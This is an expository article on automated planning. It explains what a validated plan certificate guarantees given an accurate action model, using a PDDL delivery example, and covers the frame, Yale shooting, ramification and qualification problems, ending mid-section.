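# How Far a Validated Plan Can Be Trusted: Plan Certificates and the Accuracy of the Action Model

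## What a validated plan guarantees and what it assumes

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of available actions, and searches for a sequence of those actions that leads to the goal. The list of actions, with what each one requires and changes, is called the *domain model* or *action model*. Programmers write planners for general use and modellers write domain models for particular jobs, so the same planner can route parcels or schedule a spacecraft. Chrpa and Vallati (2017), in *Knowledge Engineering in Planning*, call this separation the main assumption of the field. As a result, the planner has no information about parcels or spacecraft beyond what the modeller wrote down.

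Checking a finished plan is much easier than finding one. A *plan validator* runs the plan step by step in the model and checks that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the goal holds at the end. The plan and this checkable evidence together form a *plan certificate*. The certificate proves only that the plan works in the model, so the plan can still fail in the real world.

### States, actions and plans

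A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Any fact missing from the set counts as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. A *fluent* is a fact whose truth can change from one state to the next, such as that a truck is at the depot.

An action $a$ consists of three sets of facts. Its *preconditions* $\mathrm{pre}(a)$ must all be true before anyone can carry it out. Its *add effects* $\mathrm{add}(a)$ are the facts it makes true, and its *delete effects* $\mathrm{del}(a)$ the facts it makes false. If the preconditions hold in state $s$, the next state is

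$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a),$$

the old state minus the delete effects plus the add effects. The order matters when an action deletes and adds the same fact, because the fact then ends up true. Every fact that the action does not mention stays as it was, so a modeller who forgets an effect has in fact made a false statement.

A planning problem adds an initial state $I$ and a goal $G$, the set of facts that must be true at the end. A sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is a valid plan if there are states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ such that $s_0 = I$, each $\mathrm{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}$, each $s_i$ follows from $s_{i-1}$ by the rule above, and $G \subseteq s_n$. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) gives the same definition but also allows preconditions that require a fact to be false.

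Most modellers write all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from the International Planning Competition of 1998. PDDL has variables (the names that start with a question mark), so one action schema covers every truck and every road, and the planner fills in the particular names. A small delivery domain needs three schemas:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
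  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))

(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?x - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?x) (at ?p ?x))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?x))))

(:action unload
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?x - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?x) (in ?p ?t))
  :effect (and (at ?p ?x) (not (in ?p ?t))))
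```

In this example, one truck T starts at the depot D, package P1 is at A, and package P2 is at B. The only roads are D–A and D–B, both two-way, and the goal is to have both packages at D. The table shows the validation of an eight-action plan, leaving out the road facts, which never change.

| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | T at D, P1 at A, P2 at B |
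| 1 | drive T from D to A | T at D, road D–A | T at A, P1 at A, P2 at B |
| 2 | load P1 at A | T at A, P1 at A | T at A, P1 in T, P2 at B |
| 3 | drive T from A to D | T at A, road A–D | T at D, P1 in T, P2 at B |
| 4 | unload P1 at D | T at D, P1 in T | T at D, P1 at D, P2 at B |
| 5 | drive T from D to B | T at D, road D–B | T at B, P1 at D, P2 at B |
| 6 | load P2 at B | T at B, P2 at B | T at B, P1 at D, P2 in T |
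| 7 | drive T from B to D | T at B, road B–D | T at D, P1 at D, P2 in T |
| 8 | unload P2 at D | T at D, P2 in T | T at D, P1 at D, P2 at D |

Each precondition appears in the state one row up, and the last row contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid. No shorter plan exists. Each package needs a load and an unload, and since the only way from A to B runs through D, the truck has to drive out and back twice. (Keeping P1 on board until the end gives another plan of the same length.)

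A validator is a program that fills in this table, and it is simple enough that it can itself be proved correct. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) presents a validator with such a proof, written in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. It defines validity recursively: an empty plan leads from a state only to that same state, and a longer plan leads from $M$ to $M'$ if its first action is possible in $M$ and the rest of the plan leads from the resulting state to $M'$. The rule for applying an action takes 3 lines in this formalisation, compared with 75 in VAL, the C++ validator that most planning competitions have used.

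The exercise was worthwhile because VAL turned out to accept some wrong plans. It treated the precondition P(OA, OB) as satisfied by the fact P(O, AOB), evidently because both pairs of names form the same string when joined. The competition benchmarks had never exposed the bug. Even the verified validator relies on an unverified parser, and the meaning of some PDDL constructs is open to dispute. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) gives the example of a type declared as "either" of several others, which has more than one reading. Careful engineering can make these risks very small. Errors in the model are a different kind of problem, because a theorem prover cannot check the model against the real truck.

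### The guarantee and its proof

Carrying out a valid plan is guaranteed to achieve the goal if the initial state is right and each action behaves as modelled in the state where the plan uses it.

Let $s_0, \dots, s_n$ be the states that the validator computed, and let $w_i$ be the set of modelled facts that are true in the world after the first $i$ actions. The first assumption is that $w_0 = s_0$. The second is that, for every step $i$, if the world matches $s_{i-1}$, then the crew can carry out $a_i$, and afterwards the world matches $s_i$. It follows by induction that $w_i = s_i$ for every $i$. The first assumption gives the case $i = 0$, and if the equality holds for $i-1$, the second assumption gives it for $i$. So $w_n = s_n$, and since the validator confirmed that $G \subseteq s_n$, the goal holds in the world.

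The mathematics is trivial, and the guarantee depends entirely on the second assumption, which covers more than it seems to. It rules out interference. If a colleague collects P2 while the truck is at A, the world no longer matches the table, even though no action in the plan went wrong. The assumption also concerns the actual situation, including whatever the model leaves out. For example, the state "T at D, P1 at A, P2 at B" fits a truck with a full or an empty tank, but step 1 behaves as modelled only with the full tank.

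The assumption, however, concerns very few cases. The truck can be in three places, and each package can be in three places or in the truck, which makes 48 reachable states. From these the model permits 112 different transitions (a transition being a state, an action and the resulting state). The plan uses eight. It would still work if the model were wrong about the other 104, for instance because A has no ramp for unloading. *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016) similarly notes that a model may contain an extra action that corresponds to nothing real and still give exactly the right solutions, provided that none of them uses the false action. Someone with a finished plan can therefore inspect just its eight steps, but someone who has to approve the model beforehand can't narrow the check this way, because nobody yet knows which transitions the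 planner will pick.

The goal also needs to be checked, because the guarantee covers only the goal as written. For example, "P1 at D" is true even if the package is left in the rain outside the depot gate.

### Two directions of error

If a model allows something that is impossible in the world, it produces *negative plans*, which are valid in the model but fail in the world. A model can also rule out something that is possible, and it then rejects *positive plans*, which work in the world and would be valid in a correct model.

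Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, define the distinction precisely using sets of transitions. Let $\mathcal{T}_M$ be the transitions of the model and $\mathcal{T}_W$ those of the world. The model is *sound* if $\mathcal{T}_M \subseteq \mathcal{T}_W$, meaning that every step it permits is possible in the world, and *complete* if $\mathcal{T}_M \supseteq \mathcal{T}_W$, meaning that it permits every step possible in the world. For a fixed initial state and goal, every plan of a sound model works in the world, and every plan that works in the world is valid in a complete model. Soundness is sufficient for trusting a plan but far from necessary, as the count of eight transitions in 112 shows.

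Missing preconditions make a model unsound and can be hard to notice from data. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, consider a model in which every action has the right effects but no preconditions. Every possible successful run is consistent with this model, because each recorded action did have those effects. In the truck domain, however, the model allows a two-step plan that unloads P1 at D and then unloads P2 at D, and a validator accepts it even though the truck never moves. A single delete effect missing from `drive` is also enough to allow negative plans.

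Superfluous preconditions have the opposite effect and rule out plans that would work. If the modeller requires the truck to be empty before it drives, no package can leave its starting place and the planner finds no plan. Some researchers accept such losses deliberately. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, learn a conservative model from plans that have already succeeded. Any plan found with this model is guaranteed to work, but sometimes the planner finds none although one exists. Aineto and Scala point out that safety alone is easy to achieve, because a model that never permits any action is sound but useless.

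Human modellers also deliberately leave out real transitions. Chrpa and Vallati describe a task from a 2016 modelling competition in which a hero crossing a dungeon dies if they walk unarmed into a room with a monster. The rules of the game allow this move, but the competitors' models do not. Leaving it out removes some dead ends from the planner's search, but the model no longer matches the specification, and Chrpa and Vallati ask how easy it would be to adapt if the rules changed.

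A wrong effect can both produce negative plans and rule out positive ones. If an action leads from $s$ to $s'$ in the model but to $s''$ in reality, the model contains one false transition and lacks one true one.

### When the planner reports that no plan exists

Suppose a flood closes the road between D and B. With that road gone from the description, no plan exists, so a list of steps cannot serve as the proof. In *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) instead use a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and is closed, meaning that no action leads out of it. Any sequence of actions from the initial state therefore stays inside the set and never reaches a goal. For the flooded problem, one such set consists of all states in which P2 is only at B and the truck is not at B. It contains the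 initial state and no goal state, and it is closed because moving P2 would require the truck to be at B, and no road leads there.

To verify an impossibility proof, the checker has to go through every action at every state in the set, so the modelling errors that matter are the reverse of those that matter for a plan. Suppose a ferry runs from A to B and the modeller left it out. The proof is still correct about the model, but its conclusion about the world is false. The omission would not harm the original eight-step plan. Suppose instead that the modeller forgot that driving needs fuel. That could make the eight-step plan fail, but the impossibility proof still holds, since a truck that cannot reach B with unlimited fuel cannot reach it with a limited supply.

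A proof that no plan exists is sure to carry over to the world only if the model includes every transition that is possible in the world. Missing transitions are harmless if they stay inside the closed set, but nobody can confirm that without knowing what they are. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2012) use this asymmetry in *Counterexample-guided Planning*. They simplify a system by ignoring some of its facts, which gives a model with more behaviours than the original. If the simplified model has no plan, the original has none either. If it has one, they test the plan against the original and, when it fails, restore some of the ignored facts. Lequen, Cooper and Maris (2024), in *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models*, use the same relation between pairs of planning problems. Removing actions can only make a problem harder, so if the larger problem is unsolvable, the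 smaller one is too.

Claims that a plan is optimal also belong here, because "eight actions is the minimum" means that no plan with seven exists. If the modeller missed a direct road from A to B, the eight-action plan would still work, but the claim would be false, because the truck could collect both packages in one round trip of three drives. *Pseudo-Boolean* proofs, which combine logic with linear arithmetic, are one way to certify such claims. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025), an ordinary validator establishes the plan's cost, and a separate certificate must show that no plan has a lower cost.

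Certificates that no plan exists also take much more time and memory to produce and check. A plan is usually short, whereas Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, note that a certificate of unsolvability can in the worst case be exponentially long in the size of the problem. In one experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, the planner found 212 problems unsolvable and produced certificates for 136 of them within its time and memory limits, and the checker finished checking 123 of those. Wang and Abdulaziz, who work on actions with durations, translate the planning problem into another formalism and certify the answer there. The answer applies to the original problem only if the translation is correct, so they proved that too. There is no such proof that the planning problem itself describes the world correctly.

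### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system was built right, from validation, which checks whether the right system was built (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010, *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*). In planning, verification establishes that the plan fits the model, and validation establishes that the model fits the world. The vocabulary is unfortunate because a "plan validator" does verification, so a "validated plan" has been verified against a model that may never have been validated.

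Cesta and colleagues worked on a planner for Mars Express, the European Space Agency's Mars orbiter. One of its constraints requires every maintenance window to last 90 minutes and be centred on the point of the orbit farthest from Mars. A program can verify that every window in a three-month plan meets this constraint. Whether the spacecraft needs 90 minutes is a question of validation, and its operators are the ones who can answer it. If the figure is wrong, the plans will be correct for the model but, in the paper's words, "of no use in the real world".

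Validation has no counterpart to the table of eight steps. The closest is a procedure McCluskey and colleagues give for checking a model's accuracy. The procedure is to fill in the variables of each action in every possible way, translate the preconditions and effects into statements about the application, and check whether the action could really be carried out when the preconditions are true and would really make the effects true. This extends the second assumption of the guarantee from the steps of one plan to the whole model. They add that the check is essentially informal whenever the requirements are informal. If the requirements are in a formal language, a program can compare the model with them, but somebody still has to find out whether the requirements describe the trucks correctly.

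## Stating what an action leaves unchanged

When the truck drives from D to A, package P2 stays at B. The modeller doesn't have to write this down, because the rule for computing the next state keeps every fact not listed in the action's effects. Ordinary logic has no such rule, so a description of the depot in logic has to state separately that driving leaves P2 where it is, that loading P1 leaves the truck where it is, and so on for every other action and fact it leaves unchanged. The *frame problem* is how to state all this concisely. In PDDL, modellers don't have to write any of these statements, so they can easily assert a false one by accident.

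### The problem in the situation calculus

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the problem in 1969, while working with the *situation calculus*, a way of describing change in first-order logic. A situation $s$ is the complete state of the world at one instant. Each fluent takes the situation as an extra argument, so $\mathrm{at}(T, D, s)$ means that truck T is at D in $s$. The term $\mathrm{result}(a, s)$ stands for the situation that follows when someone carries out action $a$ in $s$. The main effect of driving is then

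$$\mathrm{at}(t,x,s) \land \mathrm{road}(x,y) \rightarrow \mathrm{at}(t,y,\mathrm{result}(\mathrm{drive}(t,x,y),s)).$$

This axiom and the facts about the start imply that the truck is at A after step 1. They imply nothing about P2, which may still be at B or may have vanished.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the difficulty with a telephone call. They wanted to prove that a person who looks up a number and then dials it will be in conversation with its owner. The proof failed, because their premises left open whether the caller still had a telephone after opening the phone book, and whether the other person was still at home. They had to add both points as extra hypotheses. Researchers call such a statement a *frame axiom*. The one that keeps P2 in place while the truck drives is

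$$\mathrm{at}(p,z,s) \rightarrow \mathrm{at}(p,z,\mathrm{result}(\mathrm{drive}(t,x,y),s)),$$

where $p$ is a package.

A domain needs many of these axioms. The delivery problem has 16 actions (four drives, six loadings and six unloadings) and 11 fluents (three for the truck and four for each package), which make 176 pairs. Each action changes two fluents, so 32 pairs are changes, and each of the other 144 needs a statement that the action leaves the fluent as it was. Variables shorten the list, since the axiom above covers every drive and every package at once, but the number still grows with the number of action schemas times the number of predicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts the number of axioms at almost $MN$ for $M$ actions and $N$ properties, because most actions leave most properties unchanged.

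Frame axioms also have exceptions. Moving an object does not change its colour, to use the encyclopedia's example, unless someone moves it into a pot of paint. Classical logic is *monotonic*, which means that adding an axiom never removes a conclusion. A modeller who has written that moving leaves colours unchanged therefore can't simply add the paint pot exception later, because the two statements would contradict each other. The modeller wants a default rule that allows exceptions, so that a fluent stays as it is unless there is a reason for it to change. This is usually called the common sense law of inertia.

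### The STRIPS rule and the conditions for its soundness

McCarthy and Hayes already sketched one way to avoid writing frame axioms. They proposed attaching a group of fluents to a "frame" and describing each action by the fluents it changes, presuming that the others stay the same. They modelled this on the assignment statement in a programming language, which changes one variable and leaves the rest alone. The early planner STRIPS worked similarly, with an add list and a delete list for each action, and PDDL later adopted the same approach. Planning researchers call the rule that unlisted facts persist the *STRIPS assumption*. Under this rule, the modeller of the delivery problem describes 32 changes and needs no frame axioms.

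The 144 statements are still part of what the model means, however. In 1987 Vladimir Lifschitz worked out what has to be true for the STRIPS rule to give correct results, and *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a formal proof in Isabelle/HOL, restates those conditions and checks the theorem. Let $f$ be a function that represents what an action really does, so that $f(s)$ is the state that follows $s$. The description of the action is sound for $f$ if, in every state $s$ that satisfies the precondition, the action is possible and

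- every fact that is true in $s$ and not in the delete list is still true in $f(s)$,
- every fact that is false in $s$ and not in the add list is still false in $f(s)$,
- every fact in the add list is true in $f(s)$,
- every fact in the delete list, unless the add list also contains it, is false in $f(s)$.

The formal version also restricts add lists to simple facts, because a compound statement can remain in the state description after it becomes false. For example, if the state description includes "T is at D or T is at A", driving T from D to B deletes "T is at D" and adds "T is at B", but leaves the compound statement in place even though it is now false.

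Lifschitz's theorem extends the guarantee of the previous section to every plan that the STRIPS rule accepts. His conditions also break "the action behaves as modelled" into parts, the first two of which are again the frame axioms. Someone who checks a single drive action against the depot can quickly confirm its two listed effects, but then has to consider whether the nine other fluents stay unchanged.

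*Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* then applies the theorem to PDDL, taking $f$ from the PDDL description itself, so $f(s)$ is the state that the add and delete lists produce. With that choice, any well-formed domain satisfies all four conditions, even if it gives the wrong effects for loading a package. So the proof confirms that the PDDL rule is coherent. To learn about a depot from the theorem, someone would have to supply an $f$ that describes the depot.

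### Minimising change

Add and delete lists suit states that are plain lists of facts. Researchers who wanted the full expressive power of logic looked for a general principle that would replace the frame axioms, and McCarthy proposed to assume as little change as possible. His version uses a predicate AB, for "abnormal", and a single persistence axiom:

$$\mathrm{holds}(f,s) \land \neg \mathrm{AB}(f,a,s) \rightarrow \mathrm{holds}(f,\mathrm{result}(a,s)).$$

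A fluent $f$ that is true before action $a$ is still true afterwards, unless $f$ is abnormal with respect to $a$ in that situation. The modeller lists only the abnormal cases, such as the truck's old location when the truck drives.

For this to work, the logic has to treat everything as normal unless the axioms require it to be abnormal. *Circumscription* does this by adding a formula that admits only minimal models. A model here is a complete course of events that satisfies all the axioms, and it is minimal if no other model has only a proper subset of its abnormal cases. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model. The resulting logic is *nonmonotonic*, meaning that adding an axiom can remove a conclusion. For example, adding an axiom about the paint pot changes the minimal models, which removes the old conclusion about the object's colour for that case only.

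McCarthy tried the method on a domain of blocks that a robot can move and paint. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that McCarthy hoped to show that moving one block leaves the others in place in all minimal models, but that the theory had unintended minimal models in which this is false. Researchers soon found a much simpler example of the same problem.

### The Yale shooting problem

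Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, considered a person, whom later papers call Fred, and a gun. Someone loads the gun, waits for a while, and shoots at Fred. Besides the persistence axiom there are only three axioms:

- Fred is alive in the initial situation $S_0$.
- After any loading, the gun is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.

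$S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. No axiom specifies an effect of waiting, so the gun should still be loaded in $S_2$ and Fred should be dead in $S_3$.

Working forwards in time gives one minimal model. Nothing forces the fact that Fred is alive to be abnormal with respect to loading, so he is alive in $S_1$. The gun is loaded in $S_1$, and nothing forces that to be abnormal with respect to waiting, so it is still loaded in $S_2$. Fred is alive in $S_2$ for the same reason. The shooting axiom now applies, and Fred dies. The only abnormality in this model is that Fred stops being alive at the shot.

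We now work backwards from the end and assume that Fred's being alive is normal with respect to the shot. The shooting axiom then implies that the gun was not loaded in $S_2$. Since it was loaded in $S_1$, it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is an abnormality. This is the only abnormality the story needs.

| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$, at the start | alive | alive |
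| $S_1$, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| $S_2$, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| $S_3$, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | "alive" ends at the shot | "loaded" ends during the wait |

Neither model's abnormality can be removed, because the gun is either loaded in $S_2$ or not. If it is, the shooting axiom requires an abnormality at the shot, and if it isn't, the persistence axiom requires one at the wait. Each model contains exactly one of these abnormalities, so neither model's set of abnormalities is a subset of the other's, and both models are minimal. Circumscription supports only conclusions that hold in both, so it implies that Fred is alive in $S_2$ but leaves open whether he is alive in $S_3$.

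The delivery plan has the same weakness if its effects are written in this style. The plan is to load P1 into the truck at A, drive to D and unload it. In one minimal model the package stays in the truck until it is unloaded, while in another it disappears from the truck during the drive and unloading has no effect. "P1 in T" stops being true once in each model, so a program that reasons by minimising change could not verify the plan.

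The intended model differs from the others in that abnormality occurs as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott adopt Yoav Shoham's term for such models, "chronologically minimal". Ordinary circumscription compares sets of abnormal cases without regard to their order in time, so it can't express this preference. Lifschitz devised an extended version that can, but Hanks and McDermott thought little was gained, because by then someone has already worked out which conclusions are right and the logical formula only records the decision. They also point out that preferring later abnormalities is not always right, since it is reasonable to think that the gun is no longer loaded if several years pass between the loading and the shot.

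Hanks and McDermott concluded that the same problem affected *default logic*, in which a rule can require its conclusion to be consistent with everything else. Raymond Reiter had proposed such a rule for persistence in 1980, under which a property that holds before an action still holds afterwards if it is consistent to assume so. Lifschitz objects that Hanks and McDermott never tested this rule, but instead translated McCarthy's abnormality predicate into default logic. He is right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* derives the same unwanted story from persistence defaults without any abnormality predicate. The problem arises because an effect written as an implication also allows the reverse inference, from Fred's survival to an unloaded gun. In Lifschitz's own formulation, effects are one-way rules, as in logic programming, so no rule leads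 from the later situation to the earlier one and only the intended story remains.

The Yale shooting problem does not arise in a plan validator, which works only forwards in time. Waiting has empty add and delete lists, so the gun is still loaded when the agent shoots.

### Successor state axioms

After the Yale result, several researchers returned to classical logic and looked for a way to generate the frame axioms automatically. Lifschitz credits Andrew Haas, Lenhart Schubert and Reiter with the idea of *explanation closure*. For each fluent, the modeller lists every action that could explain a change in it. For example, if P2 was at B and no longer is, someone loaded P2 at B. This one statement replaces all the frame axioms for P2 staying at B, because it rules out every other action as a cause.

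In 1991 Reiter combined the effects and the explanations into a single *successor state axiom* for each fluent. Let $\gamma_F^+(a,s)$ be the condition under which action $a$ makes fluent $F$ true in situation $s$, and $\gamma_F^-(a,s)$ the condition under which it makes $F$ false. Then for every action $a$ that is possible in $s$,

$$F(\mathrm{result}(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^+(a,s) \lor \bigl(F(s) \land \neg\gamma_F^-(a,s)\bigr).$$

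So $F$ is true after the action exactly if the action made it true, or if it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the truck's location this becomes

$$\mathrm{at}(t,y,\mathrm{result}(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \exists x\,(a = \mathrm{drive}(t,x,y)) \lor \bigl(\mathrm{at}(t,y,s) \land \neg\exists z\,(a = \mathrm{drive}(t,y,z))\bigr).$$

Truck $t$ is at $y$ after an action if the action was a drive to $y$, or if the truck was already at $y$ and the action was not a drive away. Suppose the truck is at A and somebody loads P1. Loading is not a drive, so the truck is still at A. The proof also needs axioms under which different action names stand for different actions, but no frame axiom.

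The domain with ten actions and 20 fluents now needs 20 successor state axioms, plus ten axioms for the preconditions, instead of 180 statements of non-change. In the shooting story, the axiom for the gun is that the gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it or if it was already loaded. The gun therefore stays loaded during the wait, and Fred dies when it is fired.

Written out for a single fluent, the PDDL rule for the next state $s'$ has the same form:

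$$F \in s' \iff F \in \mathrm{add}(a) \ \text{or}\ \bigl(F \in s \ \text{and}\ F \notin \mathrm{del}(a)\bigr).$$

A PDDL domain is therefore a set of successor state axioms that the modeller has sorted by action instead of by fluent.

Reiter's solution assumes that $\gamma_F^+$ and $\gamma_F^-$ cover every way in which the fluent can change. The double arrow expresses this completeness assumption. Read from left to right, the axiom for the truck means that a truck can arrive at $y$ only by driving there, so towing is impossible. If the modeller forgot about towing, the axioms are still consistent and every proof from them is still correct. Brachman and Levesque (2005) list as a related limit that this version of the situation calculus has only known actions and no hidden *exogenous* ones, meaning events from outside. A thief taking P2 from B is such an event, and the axioms for P2 rule it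 out.

*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which is how to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged, from the inferential one, which is how to compute it efficiently. Successor state axioms solve the first, but a theorem prover that uses them still has to derive the value of every fluent again after each action. The eight-step delivery plan has 11 fluents and so requires 88 derivations, 72 of which only show that a fluent did not change. Thielscher's alternative, the fluent calculus, uses axioms that update the state as a whole. Planners and validators also avoid the repeated derivations, because they store the state as a set and edit only the two entries that an action changes.

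### Indirect effects

Add and delete lists work well when an action has a few fixed effects, but many effects are consequences of other effects. When a truck drives to D, everything inside it arrives at D too. The *ramification problem* is the problem of how to describe such consequences.

The delivery model avoids it through its choice of fluents. The `load` action deletes the package's location, so a package on the truck has no location that driving could make out of date. Suppose the modeller instead gives every package a location at all times, perhaps because a safety rule forbids certain packages at B. Then `load` no longer deletes "P1 at A" and `unload` no longer adds a location. If the modeller leaves `drive` unchanged, the model state after step 3 has the truck at D, P1 in the truck and P1 at A. After unloading, the model still has P1 at A although the real package is at D, so the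 validator rejects a plan that works.

One repair is a conditional effect in `drive`, which moves every package that is in the truck:

```
(forall (?p - package)
  (when (in ?p ?t)
    (and (at ?p ?to) (not (at ?p ?from)))))
```

This effect is correct, but the modeller must repeat it in every action that moves a truck, such as towing it or taking it on a ferry. If packages can contain smaller packages, the effect has to cover those too.

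A *static law* states once that if package $p$ is in truck $t$ and $t$ is at $x$, then $p$ is at $x$. The law has to override persistence, which would otherwise keep P1 at A. It can also go wrong in the same way as the Yale axioms. Suppose a second law is that nothing can be in two places at once. When the truck reaches D, both laws are satisfied if the package moves to D, but also if it stays at A and is no longer in the truck. Each outcome avoids a change that the other contains, so minimising change does not decide between them.

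The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic-based AI describes the same difficulty using a car. By a static law, the engine runs if the ignition is on and the battery isn't dead. Turning the key should therefore start the engine, but the law is also satisfied if the battery dies at that moment. Hudson Turner's 1999 solution gives such laws a causal direction. In an acceptable story, every fact must have a cause, which can be an action, a static law applied in its causal direction, or the persistence of a fact that already had a cause. Being in a truck at D causes a package to be at D, but nothing causes the package to drop out of the truck, so a story in which it drops out is not acceptable.

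PDDL's *derived predicates* are a simpler device. The modeller defines a fact in terms of others, and the planner works out its value afresh in every state:

```
(:derived (located ?p - package ?x - place)
  (or (at ?p ?x)
      (exists (?t - truck)
        (and (in ?p ?t) (at ?t ?x)))))
```

This definition goes with the original model, in which only packages outside the truck have an `at` fact. A package is located at $x$ if it is there outside the truck or if it is in a truck that is there. No action may list `located` among its effects, and the fact does not carry over from one state to the next, so it can't go out of date when the truck moves. The safety rule about B can use `located` without making `drive` any longer.

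Derived predicates fit facts that depend only on the present state, such as the encyclopedia's example of a suitcase that is open exactly when both its locks are open. If the lid springs up and stays up after someone closes a lock again, the state of the locks no longer determines whether the suitcase is open. "Open" must then be an ordinary fluent, and the actions that operate the locks must specify their effects on it.

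Larger devices have long chains of such dependencies. Lifschitz describes the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still perform manoeuvres in orbit after several parts of its manoeuvring system had failed. Its programmers specified only one direct effect of flipping a switch, the change to the switch itself, and wrote general rules for how the rest of the system responds. They used the one-way form of Reiter's persistence default because explanation closure is hard to extend to indirect effects. When there are indirect effects, the actions that directly change a fluent are not the only things that can change it.

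### What an omission asserts

Suppose the depot has a gate that must be open for a truck to enter or leave, and that closes after each truck leaves. The modeller adds a fluent for the open gate and makes it a precondition of entering and leaving, but forgets to add the effect that leaving closes the gate. The gate is open at the start, so in the model it stays open after the truck leaves for A in step 1 of the delivery plan. When the truck returns in step 3, the validator finds the precondition satisfied, but the real gate is closed and the truck is stuck outside with P1 on board.

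Under default persistence, a `drive` schema that does not mention the gate implies that driving never closes it. This is false, even though everything the modeller wrote is true. The validator cannot detect the error because it computes the gate's state from the same schema. A second planner using the same file would repeat the error.

Explicit frame axioms handle the omission more safely. If the modeller left the gate out of both the effects of driving and its frame axioms, the description would not determine the gate's state after step 1. The proof of the plan would fail at step 3, and someone would have to find out what happens to the gate. Default persistence spares the modeller 144 statements in the small delivery problem and thousands in a realistic domain, but it lets the proof succeed without warning that the description is incomplete.

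Forgetting an add effect does less harm than forgetting a delete effect if the model's preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. If the gate opens by itself for an approaching truck and the modeller leaves this out, the planner may add a needless step to open the gate, or find no plan at all. But if an action requires a fact to be false, forgetting an add effect is just as dangerous. For example, if the crew is allowed to switch on an alarm only while the gate is closed, the model may permit this when the gate is actually open.

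Successor state axioms suggest a way to look for such omissions. A PDDL file lists the fluents that each action changes, so a reviewer who reads it action by action sees only the changes that the modeller remembered. The reviewer can avoid depending on that list by taking one fluent at a time and asking what could make it true and what could make it false. Someone who works at the depot can say what closes the gate without knowing any PDDL. These questions can also reveal causes that are not actions in the model, such as thieves or the wind. They will not reveal a condition for which the model has no fluent, such as the fuel in the tank.

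### The philosophers' frame problem

Philosophers also use the name "frame problem" for a wider question. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly accurate when it acts, and Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the teapot stays where it is but a spoon in the cup moves too, and almost anything might be relevant. McCarthy and Hayes asked how to write down non-effects that the modeller already knows, whereas Dennett and Fodor asked how a system could find out what is relevant without first considering everything. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards the philosophical objections as only superficially related to the original problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem describes the logical problem as more or less solved,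 while the wider one still divides philosophers, partly according to whether they think the mind works by inference over sentence-like beliefs. The wider question hardly arises inside a classical planner, because the modeller has already decided what is relevant by choosing the fluents.

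## Deciding which preconditions to include

The modeller's choice of fluents determines which obstacles the planner can take into account. Adding a fluent for fuel to the delivery model is easy, but the model would still leave out the battery, the tyres and the driver. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition on which an action's success depends.

McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A modeller can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of a missing one. McCarthy imagines a stubborn puzzle-solver who objects that the boat may have a leak and, once the puzzle excludes leaks, that a sea monster may swallow it.

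Checking the conditions one by one doesn't remove the difficulty. In *The Qualification Problem* (2001), Thielscher discusses another of McCarthy's examples, a car that won't start because of a potato in the tailpipe. Even a driver who checks the tailpipe can't be sure it stays clear during the walk to the driver's seat.

### Assuming that nothing unusual is wrong

McCarthy proposed a rule with a general exception: a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. For the truck, such a rule could be

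$$\mathrm{Poss}(\mathrm{drive}(t,x,y),s) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{at}(t,x,s) \land \mathrm{road}(x,y) \land \neg\mathrm{Ab}(\mathrm{running}(t),s) \land \neg\mathrm{Ab}(\mathrm{passable}(x,y),s).$$

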